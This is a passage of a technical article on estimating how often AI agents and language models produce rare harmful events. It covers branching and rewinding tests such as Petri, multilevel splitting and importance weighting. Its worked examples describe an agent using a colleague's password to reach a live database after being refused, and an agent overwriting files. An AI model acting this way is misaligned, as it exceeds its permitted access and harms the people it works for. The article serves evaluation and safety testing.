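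Nakash and colleagues compared DIVERT with running every conversation from the beginning, on 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks from the τ-bench collection. The table shows the results for 12 conversations per task with GPT-OSS-120B as the agent, averaged over the three domains.

| Conversations sampled per task | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
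| 12 full conversations | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full, plus 4 branches with ordinary user replies | 15.1 | 75 |
| 8 full, plus 4 branches with deliberately varied replies | 15.8 | 80 |
| 8 full, plus 4 branches with the least similar of three varied replies | 16.2 | 81 |

Branching with ordinary replies found more failures per token than running full conversations, but it found them in fewer tasks. Repeated branches from the same few prefixes can keep finding the same problem, whereas a new conversation may take a different course. With the varied replies, branching found failures in only three more tasks than the full conversations did.

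Part of the gain per token comes from the shorter branches. In the airline tasks, a conversation under DIVERT used an average of 3,273 agent tokens, compared with 4,069 for a full one. Even with the same chance of failure per conversation, this reduction would produce 24% more failures per token. DIVERT saved about 930 tokens per branch, or 16% of a full conversation's total, after subtracting the tokens used to choose the turn and write the replies.

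The advantage also depends on what the tester counts. In the telecom tasks, DIVERT ran one full conversation and four branches per task and found 30.2 failures per 100,000 agent tokens, compared with 12.9 for five full conversations. The full conversations exposed failures in 90 tasks and DIVERT in 87, but DIVERT used about half as many tokens (977,000 against 1.9 million). A tester with a fixed token budget would do better with DIVERT, but one limited to a fixed number of conversations might not.

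Deliberately varied user replies help testers find failures, but they do not show how often those failures would occur with real customers. DIVERT chooses both the turn and the message for their likely effect, and nobody knows how often a real customer would send that message at that point. If four of ten such branches fail, the failure rate from that state with ordinary customers could be far below 40%. To estimate that rate, the tester would have to restore the state and let the simulated user reply normally, and the estimate would still depend on how closely the simulated user resembles real customers.

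### Rewinding a conversation with Petri

DIVERT chooses a new reply before it resumes the conversation. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, another model directs the whole test and chooses when to return to an earlier point in the conversation. Meridian Labs, which now develops Petri with UK AISI's Red Team, lists more than 170 ready-made scenarios in *Inspect Petri*. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

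An auditor model receives a short scenario description, then writes the system prompt, plays the user and makes up the tool results. The tested model sees only the resulting conversation. At any point, the auditor can return the conversation to an earlier checkpoint and try something else. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that the tested model then has no record of the abandoned branch, while the auditor keeps all of it in its own context. The auditor can therefore adapt its next attempt to the response it just saw.

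In the documentation's example, the auditor plays a user near the start of a manic episode who wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night. If the tested model urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can go back, leave out the savings, and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. This tests whether the model still responds to the warning signs when the request sounds less alarming. After the conversation ends, a judge model reads all the branches on a single timeline with the branch points marked, and scores the behaviour from 1 to 10 on several dimensions.

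The instructions for this scenario tell the auditor to go back freely whenever the tested model declines or seems lukewarm, so the auditor makes more attempts on a model that resists than on one that gives in immediately. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 40% of the time, and an auditor that learns from its failures could do better. A bad result from Petri shows that some path leads to the behaviour. To find out how often the behaviour occurs on that path, the tester has to fix the auditor's messages and resample the tested model's response.

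### Choosing a state with hindsight

If the choice of branch point depends on what happens later in the run, the conditional rate can no longer be related to the overall rate. Both "the riskiest state in each run" and "the step before the harm" have this problem, although the second is appealing because something clearly went wrong there.

In the photo task, 0.1% of complete runs end with an overwritten picture. A tester who branches just before each overwriting would find that the agent does it again in 2% of branches. Multiplying the two rates to estimate how often complete runs end this way gives 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, which is 50 times too low because it leaves out the 4.9% of runs in which the agent received the same warning and handled it well.

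Choosing states in hindsight also distorts the conditional rate when that rate differs between states. Suppose half of the warnings are clear, with an overwriting rate of 1%, and half are confusing, with a rate of 3%. The average over all warnings is 2%, but branches from runs that ended badly would average 2.5%, because three quarters of those runs had confusing warnings.

The tester can avoid both errors by branching the first time the tool reports a duplicate name, rather than just before the agent overwrites a picture, and by applying that rule to every run, including those that ended well. Reading transcripts of harmful runs is a good way to find such a rule, provided the tester then applies it to new runs.

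A grader can also choose the branch point, as long as it reads only the prefix. For example, it could choose the first state that it scores above a fixed threshold. DIVERT's turn-choosing model reads the whole conversation, so its branch points would not support an estimate of the overall rate even if the simulated user replied normally. If the tester samples flagged states more often than others, importance weights can correct for that, but only if every relevant state had some chance of selection.

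### Why the worst-looking state looks too bad

A tester who measures many states and reports the one with the highest rate will usually exaggerate it. Suppose 50 states all have a true rate of 5%, and the tester samples 20 branches from each. The expected number of events at each state is one. Any given state has a 7.5% chance of producing three or more, which is an observed rate of at least 15%. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

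1 − (1 − 0.075)^50 ≈ 0.98

The highest observed rate will therefore be 15% or more about 98% of the time, and it will average about 18%. The tester would seem to have found a state more than three times as dangerous as the rest, even though all 50 are equally dangerous. Real states differ, so the worst-looking one is often worse than average, but the difference measured from the branches used to select it still tends to be too large.

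Shen and colleagues ran into this problem twice. After the first samples, they added continuations around the drop that looked largest in each run. In 34 of the 47 runs, that drop shrank so much that another, less thoroughly tested one became the largest. They also chose points at which starting the task again seemed better than continuing. Based on their existing data, the expected success rate for new attempts was 45%, but only 39% of 240 new attempts succeeded. They attribute the gap to how they selected the points, although its 95% interval includes zero.

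The tester can avoid this error by sampling new branches from the selected state and estimating the rate from those alone. In the example with 50 states, 100 new branches would contain about five events on average, whichever state the tester had picked. Pooling the new branches with the old ones reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Shen and colleagues' 32 continuations include the first eight, so if chance made the rate in those eight 20 percentage points too high, the combined estimate would still be about five points too high.

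## Estimating the overall rate by multilevel splitting

In the photo task, a single branch point was enough to estimate the overall rate. But some events require several unlikely steps in a row, so even branches from the first step almost never end in the event. Multilevel splitting branches again at each step and multiplies the estimated probabilities of getting from one step to the next.

### Running from level to level

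Suppose a coding agent has to update a test database, and the event of interest is the agent logging in to the company's live database with a colleague's password. Usually the live database first rejects the agent's own login, then the agent opens a file containing the colleague's password and uses it. The tester gives a state a risk score of 1 after the rejection, 2 once the agent has opened the file, and 3 once it has logged in, and these scores are the levels.

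1. The tester starts 333 runs from the beginning, stops each one the first time its score reaches 1, and saves the state. Runs that never reach 1 continue until they end.
2. The tester copies the saved states until there are 333 copies and continues each copy independently, with fresh random numbers, until its score reaches 2 or it ends.
3. The tester saves the states in which copies reached 2, makes 333 copies of those, and continues them until the score reaches 3 or they end.
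4. The tester multiplies the three observed fractions.

The last step relies on an identity:

P(event) = P(reach 1) × P(reach 2 | reached 1) × P(reach 3 | reached 2)

If 36 of the 333 runs reach level 1, 30 of the next 333 reach level 2, and 35 of the last 333 reach level 3, the estimate is 0.108 × 0.090 × 0.105, or about 0.00102.

Each copy must also inherit the number of actions left, which *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) counts as part of the state. If the limit is 500 actions and the refusal came after action 300, every copy gets 200 more. If the copies got 500 more, they would have more actions to find the password than the original run had.

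An agent may also skip a level, for example by finding the password in an error message and using it without opening the file. The tester can handle this by giving the top score to any state in which the event has already occurred. Such a run crosses levels 2 and 3 at the same time, and every copy of its saved state counts as containing the event.

The tester must choose the score more carefully when an event depends on how a run ends. Suppose the event is a false final report, and the tester scores each draft by how false it is. Every copy might reach the top level with a false draft and then correct it, so the estimate would be zero even though the true rate is above zero. In *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities*, Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018) describe this failure for random processes that must exceed a threshold at a fixed final time. They avoid it with scores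 that depend on both time and state and reach their maximum only if the process is above the threshold at the end.

### Fixing the copies or fixing the runs

The procedure above fixes the number of runs at each level, a design known as fixed effort. The tester knows the maximum number of runs in advance, but has to finish all the runs at one level before making copies for the next. The tester must also spread the copies evenly or at random over the saved states. To spread 333 copies evenly over 36 saved states, the tester makes nine copies of each state and one more of nine states chosen at random.

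In fixed splitting, every run that reaches a level produces the same number of copies. Lagnoux and Lezaud (2018), in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, analyse this design. If N runs start from the beginning, and each produces R₁ copies at level 1 and R₂ at level 2, the estimate is

number of copies that end in the event / (N × R₁ × R₂)

The tester can follow one starting run and all its descendants before beginning the next, and so needs to store fewer saved environments at any time. The total amount of computation is harder to predict. If a tenth of the copies reach each new level and each of those produces ten copies, the number of runs stays roughly constant. If a fifth reach it, the number doubles at each level and grows about a thousandfold over ten levels. If only a twentieth reach it, the number halves each time and the runs may die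 out. For a given amount of computation, the best design makes the probability of reaching the next level the same at every stage and sets the number of copies to the inverse of that probability, but the tester doesn't know these probabilities beforehand.

RESTART, the 1991 method, also makes a fixed number of copies, but ends a copy when its score falls below the level at which it was made. The original run continues, and the tester copies it again if its score rises back above that level. This saves work when risk can fall as well as rise, as when an agent obtains administrator rights and later gives them up. It would change nothing in the database task, because an agent that has opened the file cannot undo having read it.

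### Why any risk score gives an unbiased estimate

A single continuation from a saved state with conditional rate c contributes one event with probability c, so its expected contribution is c. If the tester instead samples ten continuations and counts each event as a tenth, the expected contribution is 10 × c/10, which is still c. The tester can make this replacement at the last level, then at the one before it, and so on back to the first, without changing the expected result. The expected result therefore equals that of N complete runs, which is the overall rate.

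A poor risk score cannot bias the estimate, because the score only determines when the tester makes the copies. The estimate would be correct on average even if the score had no relation to the event, as long as the score used only what had happened so far in the run. Fixed effort is also unbiased. When 36 saved states share 333 copies, each state receives 333/36 copies on average and each copy counts for 36/333 of a run, so each state still counts for one run on average.

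The argument fails if the tester gives extra copies to the states that look worst and still multiplies the unweighted fractions. It also assumes that each copy continues as the original run would have, so any error in restoring the state carries over into the estimate.

### Three stages with a probability of one in ten

Suppose each of the three steps in the database task has a probability of 0.1, so p = 0.001. A thousand complete runs contain one event on average, and the estimate of p has a relative standard error of about 100%. With splitting, the tester divides roughly the same number of runs into three stages of 333, and each stage has about 33 successes.

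If all states at a level are equally dangerous, the three fractions are independent, and their squared relative errors approximately add up:

relative standard error ≈ √(3 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 333)) ≈ 28%

The same precision would require about 12,300 complete runs. Fixed splitting with 333 starting runs and ten copies at each level has the same error and expected number of runs. Splitting could save a larger share of computation than of runs, because the copies skip the part of the task before their branch point.

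### When a few states carry most of the risk

States with the same risk score are rarely equally dangerous. Lagnoux and Lezaud divide each level into parts with different conditional rates and find that the squared relative error has two components. One remains even when all the states at a level are equally dangerous, as in the calculation above. The other is due to the differences between them:

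Σₖ (1/γₖ) × (1/rₖ₋₁ − 1/rₖ) × Var(cₖ) / mean(cₖ)²

Here γₖ is the probability of reaching level k, and cₖ is the conditional rate of the event in the states where runs first enter that level. To get rₖ, multiply the number of starting runs by the number of copies per run at each level up to k, so r₀ is the number of starting runs. This component is zero only if every state at a level has the same conditional rate.

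Suppose that in one of every 50 refusals, the agent has already copied a settings folder that includes the password file. From these states, it opens the file in half of the continuations and uses the password in 90% of those. After any other refusal, it opens the file in about 9.2% of continuations and uses the password in 1.1% of those. The average probability at each stage is still 0.1 and the overall rate 0.001, but 2% of the refusals now account for 90% of the risk.

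With 333 starting runs and ten copies at each level, the relative error rises from 28% to 116%, which is worse than the 100% for a thousand complete runs. Even with unlimited copies at both levels, the error would be about 110%, because on average only 0.67 of the 333 starting runs reach a refusal with the folder already copied.

In 51% of such experiments, there is no refusal of this kind, and the estimate averages about 0.0001, a tenth of the true rate. The tester would see about three events and, treating the stage fractions as independent, would calculate a relative error of roughly 60%, which is far too small to suggest that the true rate is ten times higher. In the other 49%, the estimate averages about 0.002, twice the true rate. Across both groups the estimate averages 0.001, so the estimator is unbiased, but a tester who runs the experiment once is more likely than not to get a figure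 that is far too low.

Specialists call this pattern apparent bias. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues found it in numerical experiments with different risk scores, reported in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2018). When they ran the algorithm too few times, the confidence intervals from two scores sometimes did not overlap, even though both estimators were unbiased.

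A better score would rise when the agent copies the settings folder. The tester could then duplicate those runs before the refusal, so that more runs reach the refusal. Starting more runs from the beginning would also help, but each one that never reaches the first level uses as much compute as a complete run.

### Letting the runs set the levels

A tester who places the levels too far apart will have few successes at each stage. Adaptive splitting avoids this by choosing the levels from the runs themselves. In the version described by Bréhier and Lelièvre, the tester first completes n runs and records the highest risk score that each one reached. The tester then repeats three steps:

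1. Discard the run with the lowest maximum score. This score becomes the new level.
2. Choose one of the remaining runs at random and copy it up to the first moment its score exceeds the new level.
3. Continue the copy with fresh random numbers until it ends, and record its maximum score.

After each round, the tester multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/n, the fraction of runs that survived. The process stops when every run has passed a chosen top level, and the tester then multiplies the estimate by the share of those runs that contain the event.

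Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela proved in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2018) that the relative error approaches √(−ln p / n) as n grows. For n = 100 and p = 0.001, this is about 26%. The tester would need 100 complete runs and about 690 replacement branches, slightly fewer runs than the three-stage design used for a similar error. The idealised setting assumes the tester can sample new runs exactly from those that exceed the current level, as would be possible if states with equal scores were equally dangerous. The error will usually be larger for a real agent.

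The 690 rounds would also be slow, because each must finish before the next begins. The tester can instead discard several runs per round and replace them in parallel. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that the estimate stays unbiased however many runs the tester discards per round. Discarding one at a time gives the smallest variance, but the difference disappears as n grows.

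The main result for realistic settings is a 2018 proof by Bréhier, Gazeau and their coauthors that the estimate is unbiased for any risk score and any number of runs. The proof covers any process that moves in separate steps and whose next step depends only on its current state. An agent's run fits this description if the state is complete. The estimate remains unbiased even though the tester sets the levels after looking at finished runs, because the algorithm uses only the fact that a surviving run passed the level. It copies the run up to the moment it first did so and samples everything after that again.

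The proof requires the tester to handle ties correctly, and ties are common with agents. In the database task, about 90 of 100 runs would never get a refusal and so would all have a maximum score of 0. The tester has to discard all 90 together, multiply the estimate by 0.1, and make 90 new runs from the ten that remain. With only three possible scores above zero, adaptive splitting ends up with the same levels the tester would have fixed in advance. If all 100 runs tie below the top level, no runs remain to copy and the estimate is zero. A tester who throws away such zeros and starts again will overestimate the rate on average.

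Because the expected result doesn't depend on the score or on n, Bréhier and Lelièvre recommend running many small, independent experiments in parallel and averaging their results, including the zeros. They also recommend repeating the work with a different score and checking whether the confidence intervals overlap.

### Weighted ensembles of half-written stories

Liu and colleagues adapted the weighted ensemble method to language models, and their work shows how much the choice of score matters. The method keeps a fixed number of unfinished responses, each with a weight, and pauses them at regular checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it groups responses that should have similar chances of ending in the event. It then copies responses in small groups and drops some from crowded ones, so that each group has about the same number of continuations but keeps its total weight. The estimate is the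 total weight of the finished responses that contain the event.

Liu and colleagues tested several ways to form the groups on the story-writing model, whose reference rate was 1.24 toxic stories per 100,000. They repeated each method 40 times, using 14,336 stories for each estimate. In the table, an efficiency of 2 means plain sampling would need twice as many stories to reach the same variance.

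| Basis for the groups | Share of estimates equal to zero | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Toxicity of the unfinished story | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| The model's internal activations, then toxicity from the eighth checkpoint | 2.9% | 2.16 |

All three methods are unbiased, but two of them did worse than plain sampling. The toxicity score measures what a story already contains, so it provides little information when the opening is innocent. The internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, apparently held earlier signs of how a story would continue. Even the best method in the table had a standard deviation about 1.6 times the reference rate. Plain sampling with 14,336 stories would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 times the rate and would give an estimate of zero 84% of the time.

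The method also worked on larger models. For requests about illegal goods, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer in 0.25% of 10,000 plain samples. With 1,024 responses per estimate, the version that began with internal activations averaged 0.31% over five repetitions, compared with 0.40% for the version that used only the harmfulness score. In two other categories, with rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, the version that began with activations averaged about 15% too low. Five repetitions are too few to tell whether this shortfall was due to chance.

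All the continuations come from the unmodified model, so a tester can regrade the same responses if the definition of the event changes. Liu and colleagues regraded responses to a second story opening after lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3. The reference rate rose from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Estimates from the reused weighted ensembles differed from the new rate by 1% to 14%, depending on the grouping. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original, narrower event gave estimates about 60% too low.

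### Splitting in simulated driving

Researchers who test automated driving have used splitting in two ways. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) branches the simulation itself. A simulated car must change lanes around an obstacle while its sensors make random errors. The risk score measures how close the car has come so far to breaking a traffic rule. The algorithm starts with 250 simulations, discards about 25 at each stage, and copies survivors up to the moment they first cross the new level. From there, new sensor errors send the copied car on a different course.

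Innes and Ramamoorthy compared the estimates with reference rates from 100,000 complete simulations. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

| Traffic rule | Reference rate | Adaptive splitting | 250 complete simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.0088 | 0.012 |
| Avoid unnecessary braking | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 0 |
| Preserve the flow of traffic | 0.0036 | 0.0047 | 0 |
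| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.000048 | 0.00035 | 0 |

Splitting's estimates were within about 30% of the reference rate for the three more common violations but about seven times too high for the rarest. The reference rate for the rarest is based on only about five violations, so it is also uncertain, but not enough to explain the whole gap. The result also depended on how many simulations the algorithm discarded per stage. For the rarest rule, discarding too few or too many often left every simulation with the same score, so the algorithm had no higher-scoring one to copy. The comparison with 250 complete simulations gives splitting an advantage, because splitting runs more partial simulations after its first 250.

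Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applied splitting to whole simulations instead of branching them partway through. They tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, in highway scenes lasting up to ten seconds. The randomness came from the scenario, which set the weather, the starting positions and the behaviour of the other cars. They simulated each scenario, discarded the safest ones, and copied the more dangerous ones. They changed the copies slightly, since an identical scenario would give them nothing new, and simulated them from the beginning.

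One study of simulated driving defined a failure as a moment when a car was less than 0.1 seconds from a collision. This happened in about one of every 10,000 simulations, which the study converted to one failure per 1,250 miles. For events this rare, splitting cut the variance by up to a factor of ten compared with the same number of plain simulations. Plain simulation was more efficient for events with probabilities above about one in a thousand.

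Engineers call this kind of method subset simulation. The tester needs a known probability distribution over the inputs and a rule for changing the copies that preserves this distribution above the current level. Such rules usually make small random changes and reject any that take a copy below the level. If the changes are too small, the copies stay close to their parents and may miss other ways to fail. A branched run needs no such changes, because continuing it from the saved state already gives a sample from the right distribution.

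### Splitting over a language model's activations

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies adaptive splitting to language models in this second way. The model always outputs its most likely next token (a word or word fragment), so only the input is random. The rare event is that a random input makes the model output one particular token. These events had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 in the experiments.

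Parulekar and Liu search over the model's activations rather than its inputs. They record the activations just before the model chooses a token and fit a probability distribution to them. The algorithm draws artificial activations from this distribution and scores each one by how far the target token is ahead of or behind its strongest competitor. It discards the lowest-scoring activations, copies the others, and changes the copies in small random steps without letting their scores fall below the current level. The event occurs when the target token ranks first.

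The tests covered eight kinds of input and three small models, which had one, two and four layers, with 256 randomly selected target tokens. The reference rates came from about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. A token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in that many inputs, so the lowest reference rates are noisy.

Parulekar and Liu also designed a new measure of error, because some standard measures are infinite or undefined when an estimate is zero. For a true probability q and an estimate p̂, they calculate

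∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p̂

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when p̂ is zero, and α controls how much larger the penalty is for estimating too low than too high. If ε is negligible and α = 1.5, a tenfold underestimate has the same penalty as a tenfold overestimate. With α = 2, the penalty for the underestimate is almost five times that for the overestimate.

The choice of α changed which method performed best. The strongest competitor divides recorded activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which tends to produce overestimates. With α = 1.5, multilevel splitting had a lower error than this competitor on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same error on the two-layer model. With α = 2, the competitor did better because its errors were mostly overestimates, which are the safer kind of error.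 Two older methods that search over inputs often found no examples of the rarest events and returned zero.

Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to the fitted distribution, which did not match the extremes of the real activations. More computation would not fix this, because the algorithm estimates a probability under the fitted distribution. The usual proof that splitting is unbiased therefore applies to the real activations only as far as the fit is accurate.

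The method estimates how often random inputs lead a deterministic model to produce a particular token. Branching an agent's run from a saved state instead measures how often the random choices of the agent and its environment lead to an event many actions later. Unlike a saved agent state, an activation has no environment to restore and no remaining task.

### Complete agent runs

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to use splitting to estimate the overall rate of a rare event in complete runs of a tool-using agent. The weighted ensemble comes closest, but it has only been tested on single responses. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* branches complete agent runs into trees whose branches share their early steps, but it uses the trees to work out which actions deserve credit during training and does not estimate how often a rare event occurs. It favours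 branch points where a different action could improve the chance of success.

One obstacle is finding a good risk score. An event such as deleting important data through a combination of tool calls either happens or doesn't, so its definition gives no intermediate levels. Learning a score from ordinary runs is hard because, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out, only about one run in 1/p contains the event. Liu and colleagues' results show that splitting with a rough score can be less efficient than plain sampling.

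The computing required is another obstacle, since each copy needs its own environment and the estimate may vary widely between experiments. A tester could first try the method on an event with a rate of about 1%. They could estimate a reference rate from 2,000 complete runs, with a relative error of about 22%, then repeat the splitting experiment on the same task to see whether the chosen score reduces the variance.

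## Correcting for uneven sampling with importance weights

Multilevel splitting copies each state at a level the same number of times on average, and it doesn't change the agent's behaviour. A tester can often learn more from the same budget by taking most branches from states that look risky, or by changing the agent so that it misbehaves more often. Both methods make the event more common in the sample than in ordinary runs. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each sample a weight.

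### The weight p(x)/q(x)

Let p(x) be the probability that an ordinary run has state x at its branch point, q(x) the probability with which the tester samples that state, and h(x) its conditional rate. The overall rate is the average of h under p. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) turns it into an average under q:

P(event) = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × (p(x)/q(x)) × h(x)

The tester can therefore sample from q, as long as they weight each sample by w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The same formula works if x is a complete run, where h(x) is 1 if the run contains the event and 0 otherwise.

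In the photo task, suppose again that half of the warnings are clear and half are confusing, and that the agent overwrites the old picture in 1% of branches from clear warnings and 3% of branches from confusing ones. If the tester takes 90% of the branches from confusing warnings, the unweighted rate is 2.8%. To correct this, the tester weights each branch from a confusing warning by 0.5/0.9 and each branch from a clear one by 0.5/0.1. The weighted average is 2%, the true rate across all warnings.

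### Choosing risky states more often

Testers usually work with a list of saved states, one for each of N runs. They give each state i a selection probability πᵢ, sample branches from the selected states, and record the share yᵢ of branches that end in the event. The estimate of the overall rate is

(1/N) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the selected states

A state with a 5% chance of being selected counts 20 times if it is sampled and zero times otherwise, so on average it counts once. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper, and they call the factor 1/πᵢ an inverse-probability weight.

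Suppose a tester starts 10,000 runs and pauses each one after its fiftieth action. A monitor reads the prefixes and flags 200 of them. The tester samples ten branches from every flagged state and one branch from each of 490 states chosen at random from the other 9,800.

| Group | Runs | Selection probability | Weight | Branches that end badly | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
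| Flagged | 200 | 1 | 1 | 300 of 2,000 (15%) | 200 × 0.15 / 10,000 = 0.3% |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 0.05 | 20 | 1 of 490 | 20 × 1 / 10,000 = 0.2% |

The estimated overall rate is 0.5%. Pooling all 2,490 branches without weights would give 12%.

A single branch from an unflagged run accounts for two fifths of this estimate. If that branch had ended well, the estimate would have been 0.3%. The 3/n rule would still have allowed a rate of up to 3/490 among the unflagged runs, so they could have contributed as much as 0.6%, twice the contribution of the flagged runs. More branches from the flagged states would not lower this bound.

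The tester has to fix the branching rule for both groups in advance. In the example, every run pauses at the same action, before anyone knows how it will continue. Suppose the monitor instead watches complete runs and flags a run at its first suspicious action. The tester can still branch from the flagged states, but should count the other 9,800 runs by how they ended. If the tester sampled new branches from the first action of those runs, about 2% of the branches would reach a state that the monitor flags, and 15% of those would end badly. This would add almost 0.3% to the estimate by counting a risk that the flagged group already covers. The tester should also choose the number of unflagged runs in advance, because stopping at the first bad outcome would make the rate look too high.

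Weights can't correct for states that had no chance of selection, because the weight would be 1/0. A tester who branches only from the flagged states would estimate a rate of 0.3%, and nothing in the results would show that another 0.2 percentage points are missing. If every state has some chance of selection, the estimate is correct on average, but it is noisy when some of those chances are very small. If the tester selected unflagged states with a probability of one in 1,000, the sample would contain about ten of them, and a single bad outcome among them would raise the estimated overall rate by ten percentage points.

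*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest uses this kind of sampling every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. The chance of selecting an item is proportional to its number of views times its risk score plus a small constant. The constant keeps items with very low scores in the sample, and items without a score get a typical one. A language model then decides whether each sampled item breaks the rules, without using the risk score. If the risk scores become less accurate, the estimate mainly becomes noisier rather than biased, because the weights depend on the selection probabilities, not on the accuracy of the scores.

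Large weights also magnify grading errors. If a grader falsely reports the event in 0.1% of harmless branches, there is a 39% chance of at least one false report among the 490 unflagged runs, and each would add 0.2% to the overall rate. When Pinterest's estimate rises suddenly, Dobi and colleagues have human experts check the reported violations that influence it most. An agent tester could do the same for every bad outcome reported in an unflagged run.

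Weights are less reliable when the tester has to estimate the selection probabilities afterwards. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. The test included only problems the model had answered correctly, and its result was about 58%, compared with 50.7% for all problems. The paper estimated each problem's chance of a correct answer from the number of steps the test could edit, then weighted the results by the inverse of that chance. This lowered the result only to 56.4%, and a more flexible estimate of the chances lowered it to 55.5%. The largest weight was only 3.83, so the size of the weights did not reveal the problem. The correction assumes that, among problems with the same number of editable steps, a correct answer is unrelated to faithful reasoning, and the remaining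 gap suggests that this was false.

A tester can also divide the states into groups and use importance weights within each group. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proposes this for finding errors in a deployed classifier when checking each case is expensive. The method draws cases from each group in proportion to the group's size. The paper proves that under mild conditions this gives a lower mean squared error than using only groups or only weights. For agents, a tester could group states by task type and use a monitor's scores to set the selection probabilities within each type.

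### Making the agent behave differently

The other way to see more events is to sample branches from a changed agent and weight them to estimate the original agent's rate. In the photo task, telling the agent not to ask questions raised overwriting from 2% of branches to 12%. If the instruction affects only the choice to overwrite, each overwritten picture has a weight of 0.02/0.12, or one sixth. A thousand branches with the instruction would contain about 120 overwritten pictures, which count as 20 after weighting, so the estimate for the original prompt is 2%. Its relative error is about 9%, compared with 22% for a thousand branches with the original prompt.

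A real agent writes many tokens before it acts, and the added sentence shifts the probability of each one at least slightly. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The weight of a branch is therefore also a product:

w = Π p(token | text so far) / q(token | text so far)

Here p refers to the original agent and q to the changed one. The product has a factor for every token the agent generates, including reasoning that users do not see. Tool responses cancel, because the tools respond the same way to a given command whichever agent sent it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that a longer fixed input adds no factors, for the same reason. If the tester also makes a simulated user more provocative, the user's messages no longer cancel, so the tester needs their probabilities too.

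To calculate the weight, the tester has to feed each finished branch back to the original agent, with the original prompt, and record the probability of every token. This is impossible if the model's provider does not reveal token probabilities. The changed agent must also be able to produce every path to the event that the original could take. Some sampling settings set the probability of the least likely tokens to zero, which can rule out some of these paths.

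### Why the weights fail in long runs

Small differences between the two agents compound over a run because the run's weight is a product of per-token probability ratios. Suppose the original agent chooses between two equally likely words at every token, while the changed agent chooses the first word 55% of the time. The average weight is 1 at any run length, but the average squared weight is (1/0.99)^L for a run of L tokens, so it grows exponentially with length.

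The *effective sample size* shows how much information the weights leave:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If 100 runs have equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one run has a weight of 1 and the other 99 have weights of 0.001, the effective sample size is about 1.2, because that one run almost entirely determines the weighted estimate. In a large sample, the effective sample size is roughly the number of runs divided by the average squared weight.

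| Tokens per run | Average squared weight | Effective size of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 366 |
| 500 | 152 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 0.04 |

At 1,000 tokens, a typical run has a weight of about 0.007, and the heaviest runs, roughly one in 1,200, together carry half of the total weight. A tester with 100 runs will probably see none of them and get an estimate that is far too low. Researchers call this *weight degeneracy*. The formula never gives less than 1 when the tester applies it to observed weights, so here it would make the sample look better than it is.

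A low effective sample size is a clear warning, but an estimate can be wrong even when the effective sample size is high. Suppose the original agent overwrites the picture with a copy command in 1% of branches and with a script in another 1%, while the changed agent uses the copy command in 10% of branches and the script in only 0.001%. In a thousand branches, the changed agent would use the copy command about 100 times, each with a weight of 0.1. About 99 in 100 such experiments would contain no script, and their estimate would be about 1%, half the true rate of 2%. All the observed events would have the same weight, so their effective sample size would be as high as possible. In the remaining experiment, one script with a weight of 1,000 would raise the estimate to about 101%.

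*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* separates the two sources of error for N independent runs:

squared relative error = (1/N) × ((1 − r)/r + D/r)

Here r is the rate of the event under the changed agent, and D measures how much the two agents differ in the mix of ways the event happens. If the mix is the same, D is zero and the error always shrinks as the event becomes more common. In the example with the script, D is about 2,500, so the relative error is about 500% even though the event has become five times as common. A thousand plain branches would have had an error of 22%.

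### Estimating rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applied importance sampling to random inputs instead of random outputs. The task was to estimate how often random inputs make a small model output one particular, very unlikely token. Each method could call the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost never find an example. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* later adopted the same task.

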